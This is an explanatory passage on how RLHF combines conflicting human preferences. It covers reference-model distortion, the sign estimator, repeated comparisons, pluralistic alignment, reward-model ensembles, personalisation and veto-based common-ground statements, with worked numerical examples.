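The penalty towards the reference model can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with η. The following numbers fit their construction, with η = 10:

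| People | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Z is by far the best response. X wins only 0.06% of its comparisons with Z, and Y wins 0.10% because one person in a thousand loves Y. So if almost all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model scores Y above X, even though 73% of people would choose X over Y directly.

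This does no harm if the model can learn to give Z. But suppose the reference model gives X and Y half the time each, and Z so rarely that the penalty keeps it rare. Training then makes Y more likely than X, although Y has a hundredth of X's average utility. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η.

NLHF avoids this problem because its opponents must also stay near the reference model, so X and Y mostly face each other. It keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model that is no further from the reference, for any reference model and any strength of penalty.

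The example needs an extreme mismatch, in which X and Y each make up less than about one in 1,100 of the sampled responses although the reference model gives little else. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. The paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how extreme a reward can be. When the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion is of order η, the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, in a representative range of penalties, it grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and in the reference model. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

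That is reassuring for developers who sample responses from the model they are about to train, but less so for those who reuse comparisons of another model's responses. In the earlier CoVal case, the reference model almost never gave one of the four responses, and B would be about 31 if annotators saw all four equally often.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, a remedy that needs no new data. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of the comparisons the reward model gets wrong, regardless of how confident its predictions were.

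If the gap in utility between any two responses varies symmetrically across people, with departures of any size from the average gap equally common in both directions, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. A reward model that gets as many comparisons right as possible then ranks responses by average utility, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The ordinary loss can be biased even then.

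The Pell Grant example isn't symmetric, because relative to the average, most students lean slightly against the information and a few lean strongly towards it. If students always choose what they prefer, the sign estimator drops the information too. A majority cycle also rules out symmetry, because under symmetry the majorities would have to follow the order of average utilities, which can't contain a cycle. Since the sign estimator maximises accuracy, it would rank the 45-voter profile ABC, as Kemeny's rule does, if each option's score could be set freely, but there would be no basis for treating that ranking as the order of average utility.

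Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, based on interviews of about 500 questions with real Americans. They had GPT-4o mini estimate how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs, then fitted a set of utilities to each person. The sign estimator disagreed with the average utilities on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for ordinary reward training. The angle between the learned weights and the true average was 41° with the sign estimator and 63° with ordinary training. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each.

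The researchers did not build symmetry into these data, so the gain suggests that the method can tolerate some departure from it. However, one language model played all 200 people, and their disagreements were typically only about 10 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about small groups with urgent needs. In theory, the method also learns slowly, needing about eight times as many comparisons to halve the error instead of the usual four.

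### Asking each person for more

If half of all answers favour A over B, everyone might be indifferent, or two equal camps might feel strongly. One anonymous answer per person can't distinguish these cases. A second answer from each person can, because indifferent people would give the same answer twice about half the time, and committed people almost always would. In the student example with η = 5, 31% of students would choose the grant information both times, compared with 25% if all students had the same preferences.

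Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can use anonymous comparisons to recover how widely the gap in utility varies between people. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough, even if the answers concern different prompts. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A developer could then maximise average utility or any other measure of welfare. The developer would need to record which answers came from the same person, but not that person's name.

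Without such a link between responses, more repetition is necessary. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how often each person must judge the same pair on the same task. One of their methods asks d times, counts the W times the person chooses the first response, and estimates the gap in utility as

(H(W) − H(d − W))/η,

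where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) is 0. The exact gap is an infinite series in the person's choice probability, and d answers recover its first d terms on average. With η = 5 and unlimited students, the estimates for the Pell Grant example are:

| Answers per student | Estimated advantage of including the information |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| True value | 0.08 |

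Three answers are enough to get the right sign here. In general, the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A variant that randomizes the number of answers needs only a constant number on average, but most platforms don't collect even that many. An early data set from the leaderboard now called Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one question.

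The weak point is the assumption that repeated choices are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, and a mild preference will then look like a strong one. Spacing the repeats out or rewording the responses might help.

Another option is to show three responses and ask which is best. Two groups can give different answers even when every pairwise vote in both groups is tied, as in the earlier example of two pairs of voters with different favourites. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three answers can identify preferences essentially completely under suitable conditions. They also mention response times, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference.

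Some apparent disagreement may come from the form of the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from answers that a forced choice hides, such as "no real difference". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly treats the comparison procedure and the instructions as part of ballot design.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | What it assumes |
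|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | Ordinary comparisons | People depart from the average gap symmetrically |
| Two comparisons per person | A record of which answers share an author | Utilities are weighted sums of known features |
| Repeated comparisons | Several answers to the same question from each person | Each answer is a fresh choice, and η is known and the same for everyone |
| Best of three | Three responses at a time | A particular model of how utilities vary between people |
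| Response times | Timed choices | Speed reflects strength of preference, not text length or reading speed |

### Can we compare utilities between people?

All of this assumes that 0.1 means the same for one student as for another. A traditional objection in economics is that no choice could show this. If we divided all the low-income students' utilities by ten, their preferences would stay the same, but average utility would be higher with the information left out.

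Even when annotators answer the same question repeatedly, we can estimate only the gap in utility multiplied by η, which measures how sensitive an annotator's choices are to that gap. If one annotator chooses A 99% of the time and another 60%, the first may care more, or may just read more carefully. The methods above assume that everyone has the same η, so they interpret more consistent choices as stronger preferences.

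Asking for ratings seems more direct, and with enough of them, ordinary regression recovers each response's average rating even when the sources of disagreement are hidden. But people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments on a five-point scale, and annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81% of the time, so a simple average would give the second far more influence. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same range would fix that, but would also erase any real difference in how much they care.

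Aouad and colleagues defend average utility by citing John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, if individuals and the group all make consistent choices under risk, and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't answer the objection.

A developer who has to give one response can't avoid comparing people. Majority rule counts every preference equally, and the Borda count gives every step in a ranking the same value, so both trade one person's interests against another's. Both are hard to defend when there is good outside evidence about the stakes. Even without a precise scale, losing a chance to afford college clearly matters more than reading an unwanted paragraph. The objection to comparing people is much stronger when the only evidence is a small difference in ratings or response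 times.

### Extreme preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group that desperately wants a chatbot to insult its opponents would gain influence, just as the students who need a grant would.

Restricting utilities to a range from 0 to 1 limits this risk. A group of 5% of the population can then outweigh everyone else only if the rest prefer the other option by less than 0.053 on average. For a group of 20%, the threshold is 0.25. Without the restriction, one person could outweigh everyone else. But the restriction doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate described earlier.

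A developer can also use a measure that gives more weight to people who are badly off than to people who are enthusiastic. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have an average utility of 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first.

In the student example, the grant information also wins under Nash welfare, with a geometric mean of 0.56 against 0.42. Now suppose 20% of users love jokes and value an answer at 1 with them and 0.6 without, while the other 80% value it at 0.5 with them and 0.59 without. Average utility is slightly higher with jokes than without, at 0.600 against 0.592, but Nash welfare is lower, at 0.574 against 0.592, because the people who love jokes are already reasonably well served without them.

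Nash welfare also answers part of the objection about comparing people's utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every response by ten, so the ranking stays the same. But adding a constant to someone's utilities can change the ranking, so the developer still has to decide what counts as zero for each person, and can't determine that from comparisons between responses.

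## Keeping several answers instead of one

A developer has to weigh people's preferences against each other only when one response must serve all of them. An election fills a single seat, but a chatbot answers each user separately, and one answer can set out more than one view. One person who asks whether to leave a steady job could get response A, the short verdict, and another could get response C, which asks for more detail. Other tasks do need a single winner, such as drafting a statement for a group or applying a safety rule to everyone. A developer should therefore check which kind of task it is before choosing a voting rule.

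### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. Applied to the 45-voter profile, they lead to different behaviour:

| Form | What the model does | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | A, B and C together |
| Steerable | Follows a viewpoint or value that someone specifies | A, B or C, depending on what the user asked for |
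| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population would | A 40%, B 36% and C 24% of the time |

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or nearly everyone agrees with it. They count it as reasonable if the evidence is only suggestive or a large part of the population agrees with it. No answer about leaving a job is correct by this definition, so the developer must decide how much support makes one reasonable. If the threshold is 20% of first choices, all three responses qualify. At 25%, C drops out, because only 11 of the 45 people rank it first. Too low a threshold creates false balance by placing a fringe view beside a well-supported one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues note that language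 models struggled to do this in 2024.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule that picks a few winners and listing them as typical answers to the question. Merging the winners into one text is riskier, because none of the 45 people has ranked the new response. A merger of A, B and C would probably look much like B, the long survey of considerations, which 11 people like least.

Steering avoids the conflict if the system knows what each user wants, since all 45 people could then have their first choice. But the rankings don't show what separates the three groups, which could be age, experience, or how much time they have to read.

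The distributional shares in the table are those of random dictatorship. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional form mainly for simulating a population, for example when researchers test a survey. For advice, it has the same drawback as a maximal lottery, since each user's answer depends on luck. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer removes those opinions first.

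A model can pass a test for one form of pluralism and fail the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains what evidence each form needs. For Overton pluralism, people must confirm which viewpoints belong in the range. For steering, the output must not only change but faithfully reflect the requested viewpoint. For distributional pluralism, the developer must name a population and estimate its opinions. With only 45 people, the estimate of 40% for A has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

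### A spread of scores for each response

A developer who isn't ready to keep several answers can at least find out where people disagree. In the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, meant to cover the variation caused by hidden context. One version describes the range by an average m and a spread s, as in a bell curve. The predicted chance that someone prefers y to z is

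Φ((m(y) − m(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts both m and s to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A second version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The model can learn the spread without knowing who made each choice, because a divisive response loses to weak opponents, and beats strong ones, more often than a response with the same average and a smaller spread. Suppose two responses both have an average of 0, one with a spread of 1 and the other with a spread of 3. Against a weak opponent with an average of −2 and a spread of 1, the first wins 92% of the time and the second 74%. Against a strong opponent with an average of 2 and the same spread, the first wins 8% of the time and the second 26%.

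Siththaranjan and colleagues measure hidden context across a whole data set by calculating an explained variance, which is the variance of the average scores across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the mean squared spread. It is 1 if every response has a precise score, and falls as the spreads grow. In their 2023 experiment with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The method therefore detected the conflict without information about which objective each label was based on. The figures have no absolute meaning, because the second version gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.41 for the mixture.

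They then used the spread to choose more cautiously, by ranking each response on the score it exceeds 99% of the time. The reward models in this table all learned from the mixed labels:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
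| Several possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since without it both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model. The best result was a drop from 47 to 25 of the 187 test pairs, on models that are now several generations old.

Cautious scoring favours responses that few people strongly dislike. With the utilities assumed earlier for the Pell Grant example, the answer that mentions the grant has a cautious score of 0.5 and the other answer 0.1, so it would win despite the 80% majority against it. The result also depends on the degree of caution. If we treat each person's Borda points in the 45-voter profile as scores, all three responses have a cautious score of 0 at the 99% level, because each is some people's last choice. At the 70% level, B scores 1 and the others still score 0.

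The version of the method with averages and spreads can't predict a cycle, because the response with the higher average always has a better than even chance of being preferred. The other version can represent only mild cycles, like those in sets of dice where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

### A few reward models that reproduce the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set, called an ensemble. Each reward model picks one response from every pair. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses y and z, the weighted share of reward models that rank y above z matches the share of annotators who prefer y. The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward model.

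Three reward models can reproduce all three majorities in the 45-voter profile, including the cycle. They rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, with weights of 40%, 36% and 24%. This is the only solution, because the majorities have 29, 34 and 27 votes, a total of 90, or exactly two per person. No ranking agrees with more than two of the majorities, and only these three agree with two. Most profiles allow many solutions, so the reward models in an ensemble needn't correspond to real groups of people.

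A modest number of reward models can be enough because a random sample of people reproduces the population's vote shares fairly well. If the developer could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error would be at most 0.01, which means a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. Finding a perfect ensemble is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always do it, even for one prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their practical method builds the ensemble one step at a time:

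1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response, keeping the split instead of replacing it with a majority label.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the actual share.
3. Train another reward model on what remains, so that it concentrates on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat until the error on new prompts stops falling.

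The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four data sets with several judgments per pair. The judgments came from people in three of the data sets and from model-based scores in the fourth. Ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by picking one side of every pair. The gains tapered off at about six models.

That is a fairly easy benchmark to beat, because an ordinary reward model also predicts probabilities. In the 45-voter profile, siding with the majority on every pair would give an average squared error of 0.115. The Bradley–Terry predictions calculated earlier miss each share by 17 percentage points, which gives an average squared error of 0.028. The better argument for an ensemble is that it produces several language models that behave differently, which a single set of probabilities can't do.

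The developer can use those language models in any of the three pluralistic ways, by showing all their answers, choosing the one that suits the user, or drawing one at random according to the weights. Drawing at random between models also preserves the mix of answers at low sampling temperatures, which can eliminate a mix produced by a single model.

Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble could include an extreme reward model. They prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary without losing much calibration. But the test measures only disagreement, so it could also remove one that reflects a considered minority view. They also advise against relying on calibration for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer. This rules out using it for some of the questions on which annotators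 disagree most.

### Answers in proportion to support

Majority rules can give all the probability to the answer favoured by the larger of two nearly equal groups. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that a model should instead divide its answers roughly in proportion to the groups behind them. They define a group as everyone with the same first choice, and require each response's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of its group's share of the population. A related condition limits how high a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences, and the limit depends on the group's size. Unpenalised RLHF and NLHF violate both conditions. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and uses their first choice, satisfies both, but pairwise votes don't generally reveal how many people rank each response first.

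Pairwise votes limit how many people can rank a response first. Those people vote for it in every contest, so their number can't exceed its lowest vote total. In the 45-voter profile, the lowest totals are 18 for A, 16 for B and 11 for C. These add up to 45, so they must be the exact numbers of people who rank each response first. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, the limits are 41 for A, 40 for B and 12 for C, which add up to 93. Based on the pairwise votes alone, anywhere from 29 to 41 people could rank A first, and the true number is 31.

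A simple way to meet the condition is to give each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. For the 81 voters, that gives A 44%, B 43% and C 13%, compared with true first-choice shares of 38%, 48% and 14%. Each answer is guaranteed at least 81/93, or 87%, of its first-choice share. Kim and colleagues likewise estimate which group sizes fit the comparisons and choose probabilities close to them. Their method also satisfies monotonicity, unlike maximal lotteries, and has a setting that moves the result towards the Condorcet winner.

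Counting only first choices ignores compromises. If half the annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, a system that outputs responses in exact proportion to their first-choice votes never outputs Y, although nobody ranks it last. With twenty sampled responses, first choices may also be so scattered that each response is the favorite of only a few annotators. If 5% of people want an abusive answer, the system outputs it 5% of the time.

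### A reward model for each person

With enough data about each user, a developer can drop the population shares and predict what that user wants. But few people make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having all users share most of the model. The shared part, trained on everyone's comparisons, reduces a language model's long list of features to a much shorter one, so each person needs only a few weights of their own. If the shared part reduced 4,000 features to 10, for example, the developer would estimate 10 numbers per person instead of 4,000.

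The theory requires people's weights to vary enough to reveal every feature in the short list. When individuals supply too few comparisons for this approach, Park and colleagues sort users into clusters and train a reward model for each. Larger clusters give more reliable estimates but fit each member less well.

Personalisation doesn't have to be very accurate to beat one answer for everyone, at least where people are as divided as the 45 voters. Giving everyone B averages 1.11 Borda points per person. If a system gives each user their favourite with probability p, and otherwise their second or last choice equally often, the average is 0.5 + 1.5p, which is higher than 1.11 once p exceeds about 41%. This calculation assumes that pleasing the user is the right aim, which is doubtful for medical or political questions.

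### Several responses for the user to choose from

A system can show users several responses and let them choose, instead of predicting which one they want. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare a model that gives k responses with a rival that gives one. They prove that the model can be trained so that, on average, at least k/(k + 1) of users find one of its responses as good as the rival's. That is 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

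The training is a game with k + 1 copies of the model. Each gives one response, and a copy wins if a randomly chosen user prefers its response to all the others. For users with fixed rankings, the proof is short:

1. At most one copy can win, and all of them behave alike, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.
2. At an equilibrium, no copy can do better by switching to a different response.
3. So no rival response beats k draws from the model more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

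No method can guarantee more in general, because if users' rankings are completely random, a response left off the list beats all k responses on it for 1/(k + 1) of users.

In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students prefer an answer without the grant information. At the equilibrium for two responses, each draw mentions the grant a third of the time, so a student sees it in at least one of the two answers 56% of the time. Ordinary RLHF, with the settings used earlier, mentioned it about once in a million answers. Showing one answer of each kind would do better than two independent draws, which are often of the same kind. Cai and Zheng use independent draws because training a model to produce sets of responses is much harder.

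Drawing repeatedly from an NLHF model may not help. For Condorcet's 81 voters, the unpenalised model always gives A, so 40 of the 81 would still prefer B after a hundred draws. If a developer trains a model to give four varied responses but shows only one, the guarantee falls to 20%, compared with 50% for NLHF. Cai and Zheng's results are theoretical, and they have no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium when there is more than one response. Reading several long answers also takes the user longer. A second model could choose for the user, but the guarantee would then depend on how well that model predicts what the user wants.

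### A statement that no sizeable group would block

When a group needs one text, a developer can still protect minorities by looking for common ground. The Habermas machine, an AI tool for group deliberation, writes many candidate statements from the members' opinions and chooses among them with Schulze's method, which can let a slim majority overrule everyone else. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a method based on the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those make up more than 1 − t of all the alternatives. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same 71% of the alternatives to it.

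In the 45-voter profile, with each response counting as a third of the alternatives, only B survives:

| Response | Strongest objectors | What they all prefer | Share they need to exceed | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 16 who rank BCA (35.6%) | B and C, 66.7% | 64.4% | yes |
| B | the 29 who prefer A (64.4%) | A, 33.3% | 35.6% | no |
| C | the 34 who prefer B (75.6%) | B, 33.3% | 24.4% | yes |

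Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement is from common ground by its critical ε, the smallest addition to these thresholds that would leave no group able to block it. The critical ε is 0 for B, 0.022 for A and 0.089 for C.

The result depends on how the developer weights the alternatives. If we add the paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below A, and weight all four responses equally, the two versions of A hold half the total weight. The 29 people who prefer them can then block B, and only A survives. If A and its paraphrase instead share a weight of one third, B survives again. Chooi and colleagues regard this dependence as useful. Suppose a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Under Schulze's method, a slight majority could elect the insult, whereas the veto core lets a small minority block it because it is only one of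 the 100 statements. Someone still has to choose a source of statements that the voters accept as fair.

To find such a statement, the developer draws many candidates from the source, repeatedly picks a random voter, and removes that voter's least favourite of those left. The last one standing is probably close to common ground. The proven guarantee is expensive, because a 95% chance of a critical ε of at most 0.1 takes about 10,800 candidates. In experiments, far fewer were enough. GPT-5 mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each on six political topics, and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The average critical ε, measured against all 100, was as follows for two of the topics:

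| Rule | Abortion | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| A rule based on vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 |

Among the standard rules, the Borda count came closest to common ground on all six topics, and the rules finished in the same order on real ballots. This supports using it when a developer wants broad acceptance and needs a rule that is easy to explain. The result isn't very surprising, since both the Borda count and the veto core penalise responses that many people rank low. The differences are also small. On abortion, Borda and Schulze differ by about a third of a percentage point.

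Asking a language model to write the common-ground statement worked well for the mixed population. On abortion, a model that saw the rankings scored 0.0030 (lower is better), beating the Borda count. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, its average rose to 0.198, worse than the 0.175 of a random statement, while the veto rule scored 0.0013. The statements a model writes as common ground may suit the general public better than the group they are written for.

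### Who defines the groups, and what they must share

Methods that serve groups separately depend on how someone draws the boundaries. Conitzer and colleagues mention that a developer can fix the groups in advance, for example by country, or form them afterwards from people's feedback. Groups fixed in advance are easy to explain, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, and someone has to decide which viewpoints a user may request. Ensembles avoid labels, but nobody can tell a particular community which reward model represents it, or whether any does.

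Personalisation can also narrow what people see. This matters little when someone who likes short verdicts keeps getting them, but much more when someone only ever reads answers that confirm their politics. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a small ensemble reduces the risk of echo chambers because it can't tailor answers to every individual. However, if the system always matches a user to the same reward model, that user still sees only one of the ensemble's viewpoints. Showing each user several answers protects better against this, though users can ignore the ones they dislike.

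Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government that wants one AI system for all its citizens, where adopting two would be like splitting the country. They also note that systems built for different groups may have to deal with each other, and could come into conflict if their goals differ. Whether a model should explain how to make a dangerous pathogen also needs a shared answer, because the explanation would put people other than the user at risk. In these cases the developer still has to choose one answer, and needs a voting rule or a substitute for one.

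### Whether preferences are the right input

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose replacing preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that a ranking records the resulting preferences without the reasons for them. Some values may not be comparable on one scale, so a person may have no complete ranking to report. People also choose against their own interests in systematic ways, for example when the wording of a question sways them, and models of random error like Bradley–Terry don't capture this. Training methods often treat a judgment about one norm, such as which response is less harmful, as if it were an overall preference.

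"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. In the 45-voter profile, the 11 people who rank C first may think that nobody should advise a stranger to quit a job without knowing whether they have savings. The tally counts this reason only as 11 first places. In a negotiation, those 11 could explain it, and others might accept it even though they would enjoy a quick verdict more.

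The criticism is strongest where annotators react to a response without thinking about what the system is for. But people also disagree about standards, so their conflicting views still have to be combined. If agreement has to be unanimous, any stakeholder can block it, and if it doesn't, the group needs a rule for deciding. A written constitution for a model has the same problem, since it is also made by combining people's principles, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis.

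Conitzer and colleagues argue for social choice partly because its methods can combine not only preferences but also approvals, grades, probabilities and judgments about whether statements are true. In one of their proposals, people justify their rankings by saying how well each response satisfies the principles on a fixed list. The system then learns to rate responses on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. This would record at least some of the reasons that, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rankings leave out. Conitzer and colleagues also expect consulting a wide range of people to make systems fairer, catch more factual mistakes and win broader acceptance, but they offer no experimental evidence.

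Collecting reasons doesn't prevent contradictions like majority cycles. Suppose three people agree that a chatbot should give a verdict only if the question is clear and the stakes are low:

| | Is the question clear? | Are the stakes low? | Should it give a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | yes | yes | yes |
| Second person | yes | no | no |
| Third person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

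Each person is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from both. The group has to decide whether to vote on the conditions or on the conclusion, much as it has to choose a voting rule when preferences cycle.

Agreed standards can still make the voting easier by removing some options. If all 45 people accepted that a chatbot shouldn't give a verdict on someone's job before asking about their savings, response A would be eliminated. That would end the cycle, and B would beat C by 34 votes to 11.
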